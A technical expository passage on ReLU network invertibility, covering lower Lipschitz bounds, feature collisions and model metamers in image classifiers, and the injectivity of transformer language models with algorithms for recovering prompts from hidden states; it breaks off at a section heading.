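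The smallest singular value of a matrix with n columns is the minimum length of the matrix's product with a unit vector. It is positive exactly when the matrix has rank n. Inside a cell, moving the input by d moves the activation by W₊d, so the smallest singular value of W₊ is the minimum ratio of output distance to input distance there. If σ is the smallest of these values over all full-dimensional cells, then κ ≤ σ.

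### Two inputs on opposite sides of zero

κ can be smaller than σ, contrary to a conjecture in early work on these bounds. One counterexample is the layer that maps x to (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)). Its only active row is 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, so σ = 1. The inputs 1 and −1 are 2 apart, but their outputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are √2 apart, so κ is at most 1/√2, about 0.71. As the input moves from 1 to −1, the output moves a distance of 1 down one axis and 1 up the other, and the straight line between the endpoints is shorter than that path.

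*Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* (Freeman and Haider, 2025) shows that κ is exactly σ/√2 for every bias-free layer that stacks a rank-n matrix on its negative. The worst pair of inputs is u and −u, where u is the direction that the matrix stretches least.

### How far the bound can fall below σ

Puthawala and colleagues proved that, for an injective layer with m units and no biases,

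κ ≥ σ/√(2m).

The paper's formula also includes the input 0, where no unit is active and the singular value is 0. It is therefore useful only if we exclude inputs on the hyperplanes, as the definition of σ does. The proof follows the segment between two inputs, which crosses at most m hyperplanes. Each crossing can weaken the bound by a factor of √2, as in the example above. Each unit's output only rises or only falls along the segment, so the changes over successive pieces never cancel, and combining them weakens the bound by at most a further factor of √m.

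For MNIST images, the narrowest possible injective layer has 1,568 units, which makes √(2m) equal to 56. An earlier bound by Bruna, Szlam and LeCun could be 0 even for layers with a positive κ. Rausch conjectured in a 2024 master's thesis that 2 could replace m in the formula, and Freeman and Haider proved it:

κ ≥ σ/2, for any number of units and any biases.

The proof uses the midpoint between the two inputs, like the earlier proof of the spanning criterion. Take a unit whose pre-activation at the midpoint is at least 0, and let s and s′ be its pre-activations at the two inputs, so that s + s′ ≥ 0. If neither is negative, the unit's output changes by |s − s′|. If one is negative, say s′, the output changes by s, which is at least half of s − s′ because s ≥ −s′. Each such unit's output therefore changes by at least half as much as its pre-activation, and the vector of these pre-activation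 changes has length at least σ‖x − x′‖.

Freeman and Haider left open the best constant between 1/2 and 1/√2, and took Rausch's numerical experiments as strong evidence for 1/2. However, an argument that uses the whole segment shows that the best constant is 1/√2:

1. Suppose x and x′ are 2 apart, and let t run from −1 at x to 1 at x′. Other distances only change the scale.
2. The pre-activation of unit i changes at a constant rate cᵢ. The unit is active on a stretch of length aᵢ that reaches one end of the segment, so its output changes by |cᵢ|aᵢ.
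3. At almost every t, the values of cᵢ² for the active units add up to at least σ². Multiplying both sides by 2(1 − |t|) and integrating over t gives 2σ² on the right.
4. On the left, each unit contributes cᵢ² times the area under 2(1 − |t|) along its stretch. This area is at most aᵢ².

The squared distance between the outputs is the sum of all cᵢ²aᵢ², so it is at least 2σ². Two inputs that are 2 apart therefore have outputs at least √2σ apart, which gives κ ≥ σ/√2. The layer (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) shows that no larger constant works for every layer.

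The argument uses only inputs on the segment, so it also works on a convex domain. For example, on the unit disc, the earlier layer with three rows 120° apart and biases of 1/2 has two active rows in its worst cells, so σ = 0.71 and κ ≥ 0.5.

The bounds of successive layers multiply. If ten layers each have σ = 1, the constant 1/√2 guarantees that the network keeps at least 1/32 of every distance, while the constant 1/2 guarantees only 1/1,024. The network can keep much more than these bounds guarantee. For example, a layer that outputs ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for each input x can shrink distances, but a second such layer does not shrink them further, because it receives no negative numbers.

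### Wider layers are more stable

The number of active units affects stability as well as injectivity. If the k active rows have independent Gaussian entries of variance 1, the matrix they form has singular values roughly between √k − √n and √k + √n when n is large. For an MNIST image and a random layer with 2.1 units per input, about 823 units are active, so the singular values run from about 0.7 to 57. With four units per input, about 1,568 are active and the range is about 12 to 68, so the smallest singular value is about 17 times as large in a layer less than twice as wide.

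Puthawala and colleagues blended MNIST digits with an input that points away from the narrower layer's average row and so activates few units. They then added noise with a tenth of the signal's power to the layer's output and tried to reconstruct three of the blends, keeping the best of ten attempts for each. The reconstructions were worse for blends that activated too few units.

### What leaky ReLU changes

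A leaky ReLU with slope 0.01 shrinks differences between negative pre-activations a hundredfold. It maps −100 and −200 to −1 and −2, which are still distinct. Three such units in a row, each with weight 1 and no bias, map them to −0.0001 and −0.0002.

If W has rank n, the κ of a leaky ReLU layer with negative-side slope 0.01 is at least 0.01 times the smallest singular value of W. If the layer has as many units as inputs, κ equals this bound, because some cell has only negative pre-activations. κ approaches 0 as the slope does.

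Wider layers can avoid this. Puthawala and colleagues note that if the rows make the ReLU layer injective, the leaky version has the same guarantee whatever its slope. This is because a leaky unit always separates two pre-activations at least as far as a ReLU does.

Behrmann and colleagues call a network invariant to a change in the input if the output stays the same, and robust to it if the output moves by at most a small ε. They write that injective activation functions "only swap the invariance for robustness". Robustness to a large change makes the inverse unstable, because a small error in the output can correspond to a large change in the input.

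Their other example is ELU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and maps a negative number z to eᶻ − 1. ELU is injective, but its slope tends to 0 as z falls, so its lower Lipschitz bound is 0. In single precision, it maps both −20 and −30 to exactly −1.

### Losing a row that the others cannot replace

A ReLU can also make a layer's inverse unstable by switching off one important unit. Consider a layer without biases whose rows are

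(1, 0.01), (1, −0.01) and (0, 1).

When all three units are active, the singular values are about 1.41 and 1.00. At the input (1, −1), the third unit is inactive. The two remaining rows are nearly parallel, and their singular values are 1.41 and 0.014. The condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one, rises from 1.4 to 100.

We can still recover the input from the two active outputs, because their sum is 2x₁ and their difference is 0.02x₂. But if one output is 0.001 too high and the other 0.001 too low, the recovered x₂ is wrong by 0.1.

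Behrmann and colleagues give a general bound for this effect. Suppose M rows remain active and a removed row a lies in their span. If each remaining row w satisfies

|w·a| ≤ c‖a‖/√M,

then the smallest non-zero singular value of the remaining rows is at most c. To see why, move the input by 1 in the direction of a. Each remaining pre-activation changes by at most c/√M, so the activation as a whole moves by at most c. In the example, M = 2 and c = 0.014, so the bound is exact.

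At the input (0, −1), only the second unit is active. Its single row has a condition number of 1, although the layer loses an entire direction of the input. The condition number leaves out directions with a singular value of 0, so it measures only how accurately we can recover the part of the input that the layer transmits.

Well-conditioned weights do not prevent these problems. A weight matrix with three rows of length 1 at 120° to each other stretches every direction equally, with both singular values equal to 1.22. If an input switches off one row, the smaller singular value falls to 0.71. A later layer could correct this imbalance in one cell, but the same weights would also have to correct it in every other cell.

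### Singular values in two image classifiers

Behrmann and colleagues measured these effects in two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. Each network has six convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, followed by a layer of 512 units and an output layer. The networks differ in the number of filters per layer:

| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
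|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide network | 32 | 64 | 64 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Thin network | 32 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

The second and sixth layers each move their filters two pixels at a time, roughly halving the height and width of the image. The networks have no pooling, skip connections or batch normalisation (rescaling of a layer's values during training).

For each of 50 test images, Behrmann and colleagues computed the matrix that describes the network up to a given layer within the image's cell. They calculated all the singular values of each matrix and reported the medians over the images. They used small networks and small images because this method takes a lot of computation and memory.

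In layers 2 and 5 of the wide network, the singular values were only slightly smaller just after the ReLU than just before it. The wide network has so many rows that the remaining ones can usually replace those the ReLU removes. In layer 2 of the thin network, which has fewer rows to spare, the ReLU reduced the singular values more.

The bound on removed rows was uninformative in the wide network. For one image, 5,120 rows remained in layer 4, and all of them met the condition only when c was about 6. That put an upper limit of about 6 on the smallest singular value, when even the largest was below 2.5. Most rows met the condition with a much smaller c, but a single exception is enough to raise c because the bound multiplies the largest correlation by √5120, or about 72.

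Depth had a larger effect than any single ReLU. Over the first five layers of the wide network, the largest singular value grew while the small ones fell considerably. Some changes to an image therefore affected the activation more with depth, and others almost disappeared. Behrmann and colleagues connect the growth of the largest values with adversarial examples, in which a small change to an image greatly alters a network's output.

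In the sixth layer, the number of non-zero singular values dropped sharply because the layer has fewer outputs and the ReLU removes some of its rows. The inverse became more stable on the remaining directions. The thin network showed the same trade-off in layer 5, where the smallest singular values disappeared and the condition number fell. The network had lost the corresponding directions completely within the cell, so the lower condition number does not mean that the activation determines more of the image.

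### What happens outside the cell

Singular values describe changes that stay within one cell. For a single layer, checking every cell is enough to bound κ, since κ lies between σ/√2 and σ. With two layers, this no longer works. The network

ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x))

computes |x|. Its slope is 1 or −1 at every input except 0, so the singular value is 1 in every full-dimensional cell. Yet 1 and −1 have the same output. No analysis of either cell alone can reveal this collision, because it depends on how the outputs of the two cells overlap.

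A local analysis can also exaggerate how much information is lost. A singular value of 0 means that a small enough change in some direction has no effect, but a larger change may activate another unit. In the earlier three-unit example, the preimage of (2, 0, 0) is a segment of length 1, but the singular value would be 0 whatever the segment's length.

Behrmann and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only small networks and that a more accurate analysis would have to include movement between cells. Their medians over 50 images also describe typical behaviour, while a lower Lipschitz bound depends on the worst pair of inputs, which may not resemble any test image. Researchers have to search across cells to find two distant images with nearly the same activation.

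## What preimages show about trained image classifiers

Suppose a trained classifier gives two very different images the same activation at some layer. Several researchers treat such a pair, called a collision, as evidence of a flaw. Their argument has five steps:

1. The two images have the same activation at some layer.
2. Everything that later layers receive passes through that layer.
3. All later activations are therefore the same, and so is the class that the network assigns.
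4. The images differ in a way that matters for the task.
5. The network is therefore wrong about at least one of them.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, because the later layers apply the same computation to the same numbers. Step 2 holds if the layers form a simple chain, but it can fail if a skip connection bypasses the layer. Steps 1 and 4 depend on the images.

Most searches find activations that are close rather than equal, so step 3 no longer follows automatically. If the later layers stretch distances by at most a factor L, two activations that are ε apart lead to scores that differ by at most Lε. The class stays the same if the highest score leads by more than 2Lε. L can be very large in a deep network, so researchers run both images through the network and compare the outputs.

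Step 4 is needed because a classifier has to discard most differences between images. If it reduces 784 pixels to ten scores, the scores stay constant along at least 774 independent directions within each cell. Collisions near the output therefore always exist, and many are harmless, such as one between two sevens with different slants. Collisions between a digit and an image of noise are harder to judge, because a network with ten classes has no output for "no digit" and so misclassifies the noise whatever the activation is.

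### Three digits with the same hundred features

Behrmann and colleagues constructed collisions in a network with ten hidden layers of 100 ReLU units, trained on MNIST. They picked a 3 from the test images that activated very few first-layer units, and chose images of a 6 and a 4 as guides. For each guide c, a linear program found the image x that maximised c·x among images with pixels between 0 and 1 and the same first-layer activation as the 3. One result looks like a 6 and the other like a 4. The network must assign all three images to the same class, so it misclassifies at least two of them.

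The linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of the preimage, where at least 784 constraints hold with equality. The 100 units account for at most 100 of these, so at least 684 pixels in that solution are completely black or completely white. The objective rewards white pixels where the guide is white but does not penalise them where the guide is black, so the images can contain stray white specks and need not look like anything a person would write.

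The activations are equal up to rounding, so step 1 holds here. But Behrmann and colleagues deliberately started from an image with few active units, which leaves the most freedom to change the image without changing the activations. The example therefore shows that such collisions exist but doesn't tell us how common they are.

### Sets of colliding images

Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, looked for sets of images with nearly the same activation as a target image. Their search keeps the target's positive activations roughly fixed, pushes the pre-activation of one inactive unit as far below zero as possible, and keeps the other inactive units close to zero. Choosing a different inactive unit each time gives several images, which they call the vertices of a polytope. Since a single layer's preimages are convex, if the vertices matched the target's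 activation exactly, their weighted averages would match it too.

Li and colleagues' first network had two hidden layers of 256 units and classified 96.64% of MNIST test images correctly. The target was an image of a 7. One search started from that image and another from a different one, and each produced five vertices. They then drew 2,000 random weighted averages of each set of five. The network classified all of them as 7, with a probability that rounds to 1. The vertices from the first search still look like sevens, but those from the second clearly do not.

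The second network was VGG-16, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and the search matched activations in its first fully connected layer. In each set, the network again assigned all 2,000 averages to the target's class, with probabilities between 0.963 and 0.996. A preimage through many layers need not be convex in pixel space, so convexity does not guarantee this result, and the samples are more informative here than in the MNIST experiment. However, they cover only mixtures of a few images.

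The MNIST vertices were 12 to 13% as far apart as two typical MNIST images, and the VGG-16 vertices were 12 to 24% as far apart as two typical photographs. People can barely see these differences. In one VGG-16 example, the colour values typically differ by about 13, if they run from 0 to 255.

To make the differences visible, Li and colleagues restricted the search to blends of existing image patches. They collected 37 million patches of 32 × 32 pixels, retrieved those most similar to each part of a photograph of a church, and searched over combinations of them. One search matched the activation of the church, and the other matched the activation of a cleaver. In the two searches, the vertices were 23% and 26% as far apart as typical photographs, and the network still assigned every sampled average of the vertices to the target's class.

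However, the match was looser. The network gave the cleaver photograph a probability of 0.999, but the blends that were supposed to match it averaged only 0.800, which could not happen if the activations were equal.

NeurIPS accepted the work in 2019 and published the referees' reports. One referee found that the vertices looked similar or had clear artefacts, and noticed traces of the target even in the patch version. If an image of a church contains a faint cleaver, classifying it as a cleaver is less obviously a mistake, which weakens step 4.

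### What the weights lose and what ReLU adds

A collision can come from the ReLU or from the kernel of the weight matrix, in which case it occurs whatever the activation function. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for networks that process graphs in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, noting that inactive ReLU units add undetected directions to those in the kernel.

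MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the kernel of a 100-unit layer has at least 684 dimensions, and that of a 256-unit layer has at least 528. Both MNIST networks would therefore have had collisions even with a leaky ReLU or no activation function. VGG-16 takes images with 150,528 colour values, and its first fully connected layer has 4,096 units, so within a cell the input can vary in at least 146,432 dimensions without changing that layer's activation.

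Limits on pixel values do not alter this conclusion much. About four fifths of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit, or roughly 630, are black and can only become brighter. If the weights of a 100-unit layer are independent and random, Cover's theorem implies that some way of brightening these pixels almost certainly leaves all 100 pre-activations unchanged. The probability that none does equals the probability of getting fewer than 100 heads in 629 fair coin tosses, which is practically zero.

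ReLU makes the preimages larger. If half of the 256 units are active, the activation gives 128 equations instead of 256, and the preimage can have 656 dimensions instead of 528. We could test whether the altered digits depend on this by repeating Behrmann and colleagues' linear program with all 100 pre-activations fixed, not only the positive ones. If the result still looked like a 6, the collision would not depend on the ReLU.

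The geometry of gradient descent helps separate the two causes in Li and colleagues' MNIST experiment. The gradient of any function of Wx + b is a weighted sum of the rows of W, so plain gradient descent on the pixels, without pixel limits, never changes the image's component in the kernel of W. If the search starts from another digit, the result keeps that digit's component in at least 528 dimensions. If the rows of W pointed in random directions, these dimensions would contain about two thirds of the squared distance between the two digits. This would explain why the vertices from the second search do not look like sevens. The five vertices from one starting image share the same kernel component, so only the ReLU, or an imperfect match, can explain their differences. A search method that rescales the step for each pixel separately would mix the two causes.

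The word "vertices" is also imprecise here. Without limits on pixel values, the exact preimage contains a shifted copy of the kernel, so it is unbounded and has no vertices. Five images span at most four of its dimensions.

Li and colleagues attribute the polytopes to the architecture, and to the activation function in particular, rather than to the weights. They conclude that training on different data cannot in general remove them. Whether this is right depends on the width of the layer:

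| Units for 784 pixels | Collisions on the whole input space |
|---|---|
| fewer than 784 | every input has them, with any activation function |
| 784 to 1,567 | some inputs must have them with ReLU, even if the weights lose nothing |
| 1,568 or more | depends on the weights and biases |

Their 256-unit layer is in the first row of the table, so they are right that retraining cannot remove its collisions, but the main reason is its width. Their explanation fits layers in the second row best. It fails for the third row because a ReLU layer whose weight rows come in opposite pairs can be injective.

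Behrmann and colleagues also trained a layer of 3,500 units, which is better for studying the effect of ReLU. The layer is wide enough for its weight matrix to have rank 784. If it does, the weights lose no information and every collision comes from the ReLU. However, the altered digits come from the 100-unit network, so they do not show whether ReLU alone can make a 3 collide with a 6.

### What one reconstruction hides

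Mahendran and Vedaldi's method also looks for an image with a given activation, but it often returns a recognisable version of the original photograph. This is consistent with the collisions, because each run returns only one of the many images that share the activation.

For a single unit with pre-activation x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, the preimage of the output 3 is the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 5, and the choice of method determines which point on it we find. Gradient descent moves only parallel to (1, 2), so its result depends on where it starts. From (4, 2), it ends at (3.4, 0.8). If we also penalise the difference between the two inputs very slightly, as a smoothness penalty would, the best solution becomes (5/3, 5/3). Neither result shows that the preimage is an infinite line.

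Mahendran and Vedaldi penalise extreme pixel values and total variation, which measures the differences between neighbouring pixels and is high in noisy images. The reconstruction therefore depends on both the activation and the penalties, and we cannot separate their effects by looking at the image.

Li and colleagues suggest that reconstructions may also look natural because of where gradient descent stops. The error reaches zero once the image enters the preimage, so the result tends to lie near the preimage's edge, where it may happen to resemble the target. This is a conjecture, but their patch experiment supports part of it. The experiment produced images with little fine-grained noise that still did not look like the target, so the penalty on noise cannot fully explain why reconstructions look natural.

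### Metamers and human recognition

In colour vision research, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). A model metamer is an image or sound that gives nearly the same activation as a natural one at a chosen layer. They made each one by starting from noise and running 24,000 steps of gradient descent on the input, with no penalty for looking unnatural.

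The starting noise left many ReLU units inactive, and the gradient through an inactive unit is zero. During the search, Feather and colleagues therefore computed gradients as if the ReLU in the matched layer had a slope of 1 everywhere. In networks with skip connections, they matched only layers where all the branches merge, which makes step 2 of the argument valid.

A metamer qualified only if its activation was closer to the target's than chance would explain, according to three measures. The chance level came from comparing a million random pairs of training examples. The network also had to assign the metamer to the same class as the original. Correlations between matched activations were typically close to 1, but the activations were never exactly equal.

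Human participants then saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or aeroplane. This task addresses step 4 directly. It measures whether people still recognise the same kind of object in a metamer, even though they can usually see that it differs from the original.

For ten networks trained to recognise objects, people recognised metamers from early layers well, but their accuracy fell with depth to near chance (about 6%) at the last layers. Many metamers from the last layers look like noise. Results were similar for two networks trained to recognise spoken words and for image networks trained without category labels.

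These results show that the preimage of a photograph's activation contains images in which people recognise nothing. It also always contains the original photograph, so the results do not show that late layers respond only to noise. Starting from noise makes unrecognisable images easier to find, because the search can leave noise that barely affects the activation. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not sample the possible metamers evenly, so we cannot infer from the failure rate what share of a preimage is unrecognisable.

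With Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties, people recognised more metamers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, but still far fewer than natural images. Strong penalties also made it harder to match the target activations. At AlexNet's first ReLU layer, only 2 of 400 images met the acceptance criteria under the strongest smoothness penalty.

Adversarial training helped more. It teaches the network to correctly classify images that have been slightly altered to mislead it. Networks trained this way had more recognisable metamers than standard networks, though metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Both kinds of network had the same architecture, so the difference must come from the weights. Training therefore affects which images collide, even where the architecture guarantees that collisions exist.

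A network that resists small misleading changes to its input can still be insensitive to large meaningful ones. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between this resistance and how well people recognised the metamers. Recognisable metamers don't guarantee a good classifier either, since a network that copies its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers without classifying anything.

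Each person may also have metamers that nobody else would recognise, in which case unrecognisable metamers might be a normal feature of any system that recognises objects. Feather and colleagues cannot rule this out, because nobody can run the same search on a human brain. Their main reply is that adversarial training and some changes to the architecture reduce the effect, so it is not inevitable.

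### Collisions specific to one network

Like people, other networks usually fail to recognise a late metamer generated from one network. Feather and colleagues found that how well people recognised a metamer correlated strongly with how well other networks did. This suggests that many collisions are peculiar to one trained network and are not necessary for recognising objects.

If so, matching several networks at once should give better images, because the result must lie close to a preimage of every network. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, using groups of three or four networks. They adjusted each image for ten steps on one network, then ten on the next, and repeated the cycle 4,000 times. About 25 networks outside the group then classified the results. On average, they correctly classified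 42% of the images matched at late layers, compared with usually less than 20% in earlier experiments.

Groups of convolutional networks did well, but groups of standard transformers produced metamers that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognise. Lukas and colleagues did not test the images on people. Other networks are an imperfect substitute, as this last result shows, because a small amount of noise can mislead a network without making an image hard for a person to recognise.

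The search method also matters. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares gradient-based metamers with images found by a gradient-free search. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised the gradient-free images far more often, even though these images were further from the original photograph than the metamers were, and further than other natural images typically are. Pixel distance, which Li and colleagues used to measure the size of their polytopes, is therefore a poor guide to whether a change affects what an image shows.

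Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, tested how well metamers made for one type of network work for others. They used 80 image classifiers from 15 architecture families to predict activity in two areas of the human visual cortex. For each target image and family, they made one metamer that preserved the predictions of all the networks in that family, which gave 9,000 metamers in total. They measured errors on a scale where 1 is the average squared difference between the predictions for two unrelated images. The average error was 0.087 for networks in the same family and 0.413 for networks in other families.

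A metamer made for one family thus preserves much, but far from all, of what another family predicts. These metamers match predicted brain activity, a weaker requirement than matching a whole layer. Each prediction starts by compressing the layer's activation to 256 numbers, so many different inputs would produce the same prediction whatever activation function the network used.

### Reading a network through its cells

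Some researchers explain what a trained network has learned by using its cells rather than its preimages. A common approach is to look for directions in a layer's activation space that represent features, such as fur or wheels, and to treat moving further in a direction as more of the same feature. This can fail in a ReLU network, because scaling an activation can switch later units on or off and so change its effect.

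The polytope lens is a proposal to describe networks in terms of groups of neighbouring cells. Within a cell, the later layers act as a single affine map. Crossing one boundary usually switches only one unit on or off, so neighbouring cells should have similar maps. A network can process two inputs similarly by placing their activations in nearby cells.

Proponents of the lens predicted that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They measured density by counting the units that switched between two activations and dividing by the distance between the activations. In an image classifier, they found a small difference in the predicted direction, which became clearer in later layers. Another prediction was less successful, because when they scaled activations up, the network often changed its classification in regions with few boundaries.

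One objection is that every ReLU network has cells, even one with random weights that has learned nothing, so evidence for the lens has to come from differences between trained and untrained networks. Proponents found that boundaries in a trained network are densest in a shell around the origin, a peak that untrained networks lack. But the peak also appears along directions of pure noise, so it is weak evidence that boundaries separate meanings.

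Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, use cells to explain individual decisions of networks that control autonomous systems. To explain why a network chose an action, they take the inequalities that define the input's cell, add those that require the chosen action to have the highest score, and use linear programs to remove the redundant ones. To explain why it did not choose another action, they move through neighbouring cells until they find one where the network chooses that action. They consider it generally infeasible to list all the cells, even for small networks.

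These explanations describe the network exactly, but they can include conditions that are irrelevant to the decision. For example, if the earlier network f(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) accepts an input when the output is at least 0.5, this method explains the decision for x = 0.3 by 0 < x ≤ 0.5. The upper limit matters, but x > 0 is only the edge of a cell, and the network also accepts −0.3. For an MNIST image, each inequality can involve 784 pixels, so even a short list of inequalities would be hard to interpret.

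## Skip connections and language models

A skip connection can keep colliding inputs distinguishable, because it adds the input x of a group of layers g back to their output. Later layers then receive

x + g(x)

instead of g(x) alone.

For a scalar input x, x + ReLU(x) equals 2x when x is positive and x when x is negative. This function is strictly increasing and therefore injective, although ReLU alone is not injective. But x + ReLU(−x) equals ReLU(x), because the two terms cancel for every negative x. The addition causes this loss of information, since each term has different values at −1 and −2 but their sum is 0 at both.

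Suppose a ReLU layer inside g gives two different inputs x and x′ the same activation. If g has no bypass of its own, then g(x) = g(x′), so the sums x + g(x) and x′ + g(x′) differ by exactly x − x′ and the inputs remain distinct after the addition. Two different inputs give the same sum only if g(x′) − g(x) = x − x′, which is impossible if g always changes by less than its input does.

The function x + cReLU(−x) equals (1 − c)x for negative x. With c = 0.99 it is a leaky ReLU with slope 0.01, with c = 1 it is a ReLU, and with c = 2 it is |x|. When c > 1, negative inputs can have the same output as positive ones, but a given pair does so for only one value of c. For example, 1 and −2 have the same output only if c = 1.5.

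### A theorem about prompts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector called its embedding. In a transformer, the standard architecture, a series of blocks updates these vectors. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, and both layers have skip connections. The vectors after each block are called hidden states. In decoder-only transformers such as GPT-2 and Llama, a hidden state depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it. The model predicts the next token from the final hidden state at the last position.

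Some of these components lose information about continuous inputs. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, so adding the same number to every entry does not change its output. But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, with probability 1 over the random initial weights, different prompts have different final states at the last position.

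The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so there are finitely many prompts. The initial weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Training must take finitely many gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. The activation function must be real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. GELU, SiLU and tanh meet this condition.

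For two different prompts, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their final states when the model has parameters θ. Because every component of the model is analytic, h is analytic. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, so finding one θ that separates the prompts is enough to prove that they collide with probability 0. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can switch off all the blocks and give those two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts differ only earlier, an attention layer can copy information about the differing token to the last position. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that some pair collides is also 0.

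Nikolaou and colleagues also show that training does not move the parameters to a point where two prompts collide. A gradient step is locally invertible except on a set of zero volume, so it cannot compress a region of positive volume into the zero-volume set where collisions occur.

### Whether ReLU is covered

The theorem does not cover ReLU, which has no power series around 0. Nikolaou and colleagues list 18 language models, all with analytic activation functions. They mention non-smooth activation functions as one way to create collisions deliberately. The theorem also does not cover some current models. According to *Training nGPT* (2026), the Nemotron-3 architecture uses squared ReLU, which squares positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

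An analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. ReLU is constant on a half-line but not everywhere, so h can be zero on a region of positive volume without being zero everywhere. For example, a unit ReLU(wx + b) outputs 0 at both x = −1 and x = −2 whenever b − w and b − 2w are both at most 0. If w and b are independent standard normal variables, this happens about 45% of the time.

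Adding a skip connection solves the problem in this example. The output becomes x + vReLU(wx + b). If the unit is inactive for both inputs, the outputs are −1 and −2. If it is active for both, the outputs are equal only when vw = −1, which has probability 0 for random weights. If it is active for only one, a collision again requires an exact equality.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, leaves ReLU models outside the formal results but notes that other mathematical tools could cover them. For transformers with skip connections, a small change to the original proof is enough. Fix which units are active for each of the two prompts. Each ReLU then multiplies its input by 0 or 1, so h becomes analytic. It is not zero everywhere, because we can set the weights that follow the ReLUs to zero and separate the prompts through embeddings and attention as before.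 There are finitely many combinations of activation patterns, so collisions still have probability 0 at the start of training.

The proof for gradient steps extends in the same way. When all the parameters are zero, the derivative of a gradient step does not depend on the activation pattern and is invertible for step sizes below 1. The argument fails without skip connections, because if all of a layer's units are inactive for both prompts, later layers receive the same input for both and cannot distinguish them.

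The skip connections matter in practice because the ReLU layers in such models often have too few active units to determine their inputs. *BitSparse* (2026) reports the share of zeros in the feed-forward layers of two language models with squared ReLU. In a model with 162 million parameters, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training. With four units per input, a common ratio, the number of active units per input would fall from 2 to 0.72. In Nemotron-H-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, 92.7% of the values were zero. A layer with that many zeros would need almost 14 units per input to have as many active units as inputs.

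### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from sources including Wikipedia and Python code, and compared the last-position states of all 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below about 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first block and 0.62 after the last. In a more demanding test, they added every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. This gave 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B, again without a collision. The closest pairs they inspected were mostly pieces of code that differed only in line breaks at the end.

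On a computer, however, some prompts must produce the same state. A state in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers. If each takes 16 bits, there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible states. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or about 17 bits per token, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than there are states. The model accepts prompts more than 30 times as long. This does not contradict the theorem, which treats states as exact real numbers. Almost all of these prompts are random strings that nobody would write.

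Storing the states less precisely makes collisions easier to find. Von Strauss tested Llama 3 and Qwen models on prompts drawn from 100,000 texts and found no collisions when the states were stored with 8 bits per number. With 4 bits, a small number of prompts collided, mostly in deeper layers. Rounding cannot cause a collision if it moves every state by less than half the smallest distance between two states.

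### Recovering the text

The theorem implies that the final state at the last position almost surely determines the prompt, but it doesn't give an efficient way to find that prompt. SIPIT, the recovery algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then fixes that token and repeats the search at each later position in turn. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, this takes at most about a million trials, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

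SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour per prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) tested a different search on the last layer of GPT-2 small. For each position, the search puts a vector in place of the token's embedding and adjusts it until the model produces nearly the right state. It then tests actual tokens, starting with those whose embeddings are nearest to the vector. The search exactly recovered 66.9% of 450 10-token prompts from web pages with the standard settings, and 97.5% of 200 such prompts with more computation.

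Słowikowski and Majewski tested up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000 and doubled the maximum number of optimisation steps. They attribute the improvement to the extra tokens, but a separate experiment with the larger number of steps and only 2,000 tokens reached about 84%, so both changes probably helped. In a comparison on 100 prompts, their method recovered 73% with the standard settings and 96% with more computation, while SIPIT recovered all of them and was at least 27 times as fast.

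Most errors involved very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. The method recovered names, technical terms and digits much more reliably, and these are often the most sensitive parts of a text. SIPIT recovered the same prompts without error, so the errors do not mean that the states had lost information.

### Why text can be one-to-one when vectors are not

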